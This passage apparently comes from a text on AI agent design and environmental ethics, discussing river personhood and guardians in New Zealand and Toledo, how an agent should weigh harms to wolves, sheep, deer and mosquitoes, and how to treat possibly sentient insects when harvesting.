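The law treats some rivers as legal persons. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament passed an Act giving this status to the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua. It was part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river, who had pursued their claims for well over a century. The Act describes the river as a living whole from the mountains to the sea. Two guardians represent it, one nominated by the tribes with interests in the river and one by the government.

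The river can be a legal person without having feelings, just as a company can. Its personhood isn't simply a version of Leopold's view either. The table at the start of this section separates the river's condition from people's interests, and a Whanganui saying, "I am the river, and the river is me", contradicts that separation.

A designer can rely on guardians instead of inventing a value function. An agent that manages irrigation could ask them how much water it may take, or follow a minimum flow they have set. The guardians, rather than the farmer who wants the water, would then decide what counts as harm to the river. They can't answer a question every minute, so the agent would mostly depend on limits agreed beforehand. Guardians can also be wrong or disagree, and they can't override everyone else. The 2017 Act, for example, left existing rights to use the water in place.

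Without guardians or limits, a right for nature may be too vague to follow. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A federal judge struck the measure down a year later, partly because it was unclear which conduct would violate it. An agent with a coefficient for the lake but no definition of the lake's value would likewise be unable to tell which actions would harm it.

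Individual animals have had less success in court than ecosystems, although the case that they have interests of their own is much stronger. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a person who could challenge her confinement.

### Wolves and mosquitoes

Animals can be dangerous without being responsible for it. A wolf in a sheepfold is an innocent threat, so the exemption for harm to liable attackers does not apply and the wolf's losses count in full. An agent that looks after the sheep can still stop the wolf. Suppose the wolf will otherwise kill six sheep, each losing 5 points, for a total of 30. Shooting the wolf makes it lose 10 points. Flashing lights make it lose 1 point and drive it away four times in five, so the expected harm is 1 + 0.2 · 30 = 7 points. The agent should try the lights first.

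For wild animals such as deer, the baseline should be what happens if the agent does nothing, unless its job is to protect them. If the baseline were a world without attacks, the agent would lose points for every deer a wolf killed and might set out to eliminate wolves. Some philosophers think suffering in the wild is a reason to intervene, but wolves violate nobody's rights, and Leopold's bare mountainsides suggest how badly a well-meant intervention can turn out.

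Mosquitoes that carry malaria are an easier case for anyone who weighs harms to individuals, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and a mosquito may feel nothing. There is a serious objection to eliminating them only if species matter for their own sake, and even then the human deaths should outweigh it.

### Counting every insect

The simulated farm contains animals from mice to cows but no insects, though a real field may contain millions. Suppose that harvesting a field kills 10 million insects, that each has a 1% chance of being sentient, and that a sentient insect loses 0.01 points by dying. The expected loss is 1,000 points, so if the harvest is worth 300, the agent doesn't harvest. If the chance of sentience is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 100 points and the agent harvests. Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, so the agent's decision is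 close to arbitrary. The same calculation could stop the agent from driving a car or mowing a lawn.

Dying may not be a loss for an insect. If most insects' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, an agent that maximises expected welfare would have a reason to kill all the insects in a field.

Excluding insects would avoid this, but it would also let the agent kill them for no reason. A better rule is to let beings whose sentience is very doubtful influence how the agent does a task, but not whether it does it. For example, the designer could allow the agent to give up at most 5% of the task reward for their sake. If harvesting in the evening killed half as many insects but lost 10 of the 300 points, the agent would wait until evening.

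The 5% is also arbitrary, and it is far too low if insects do suffer. But the remedy would then have to include different pesticides and crops, which governments and farmers can choose but a harvesting agent can't.
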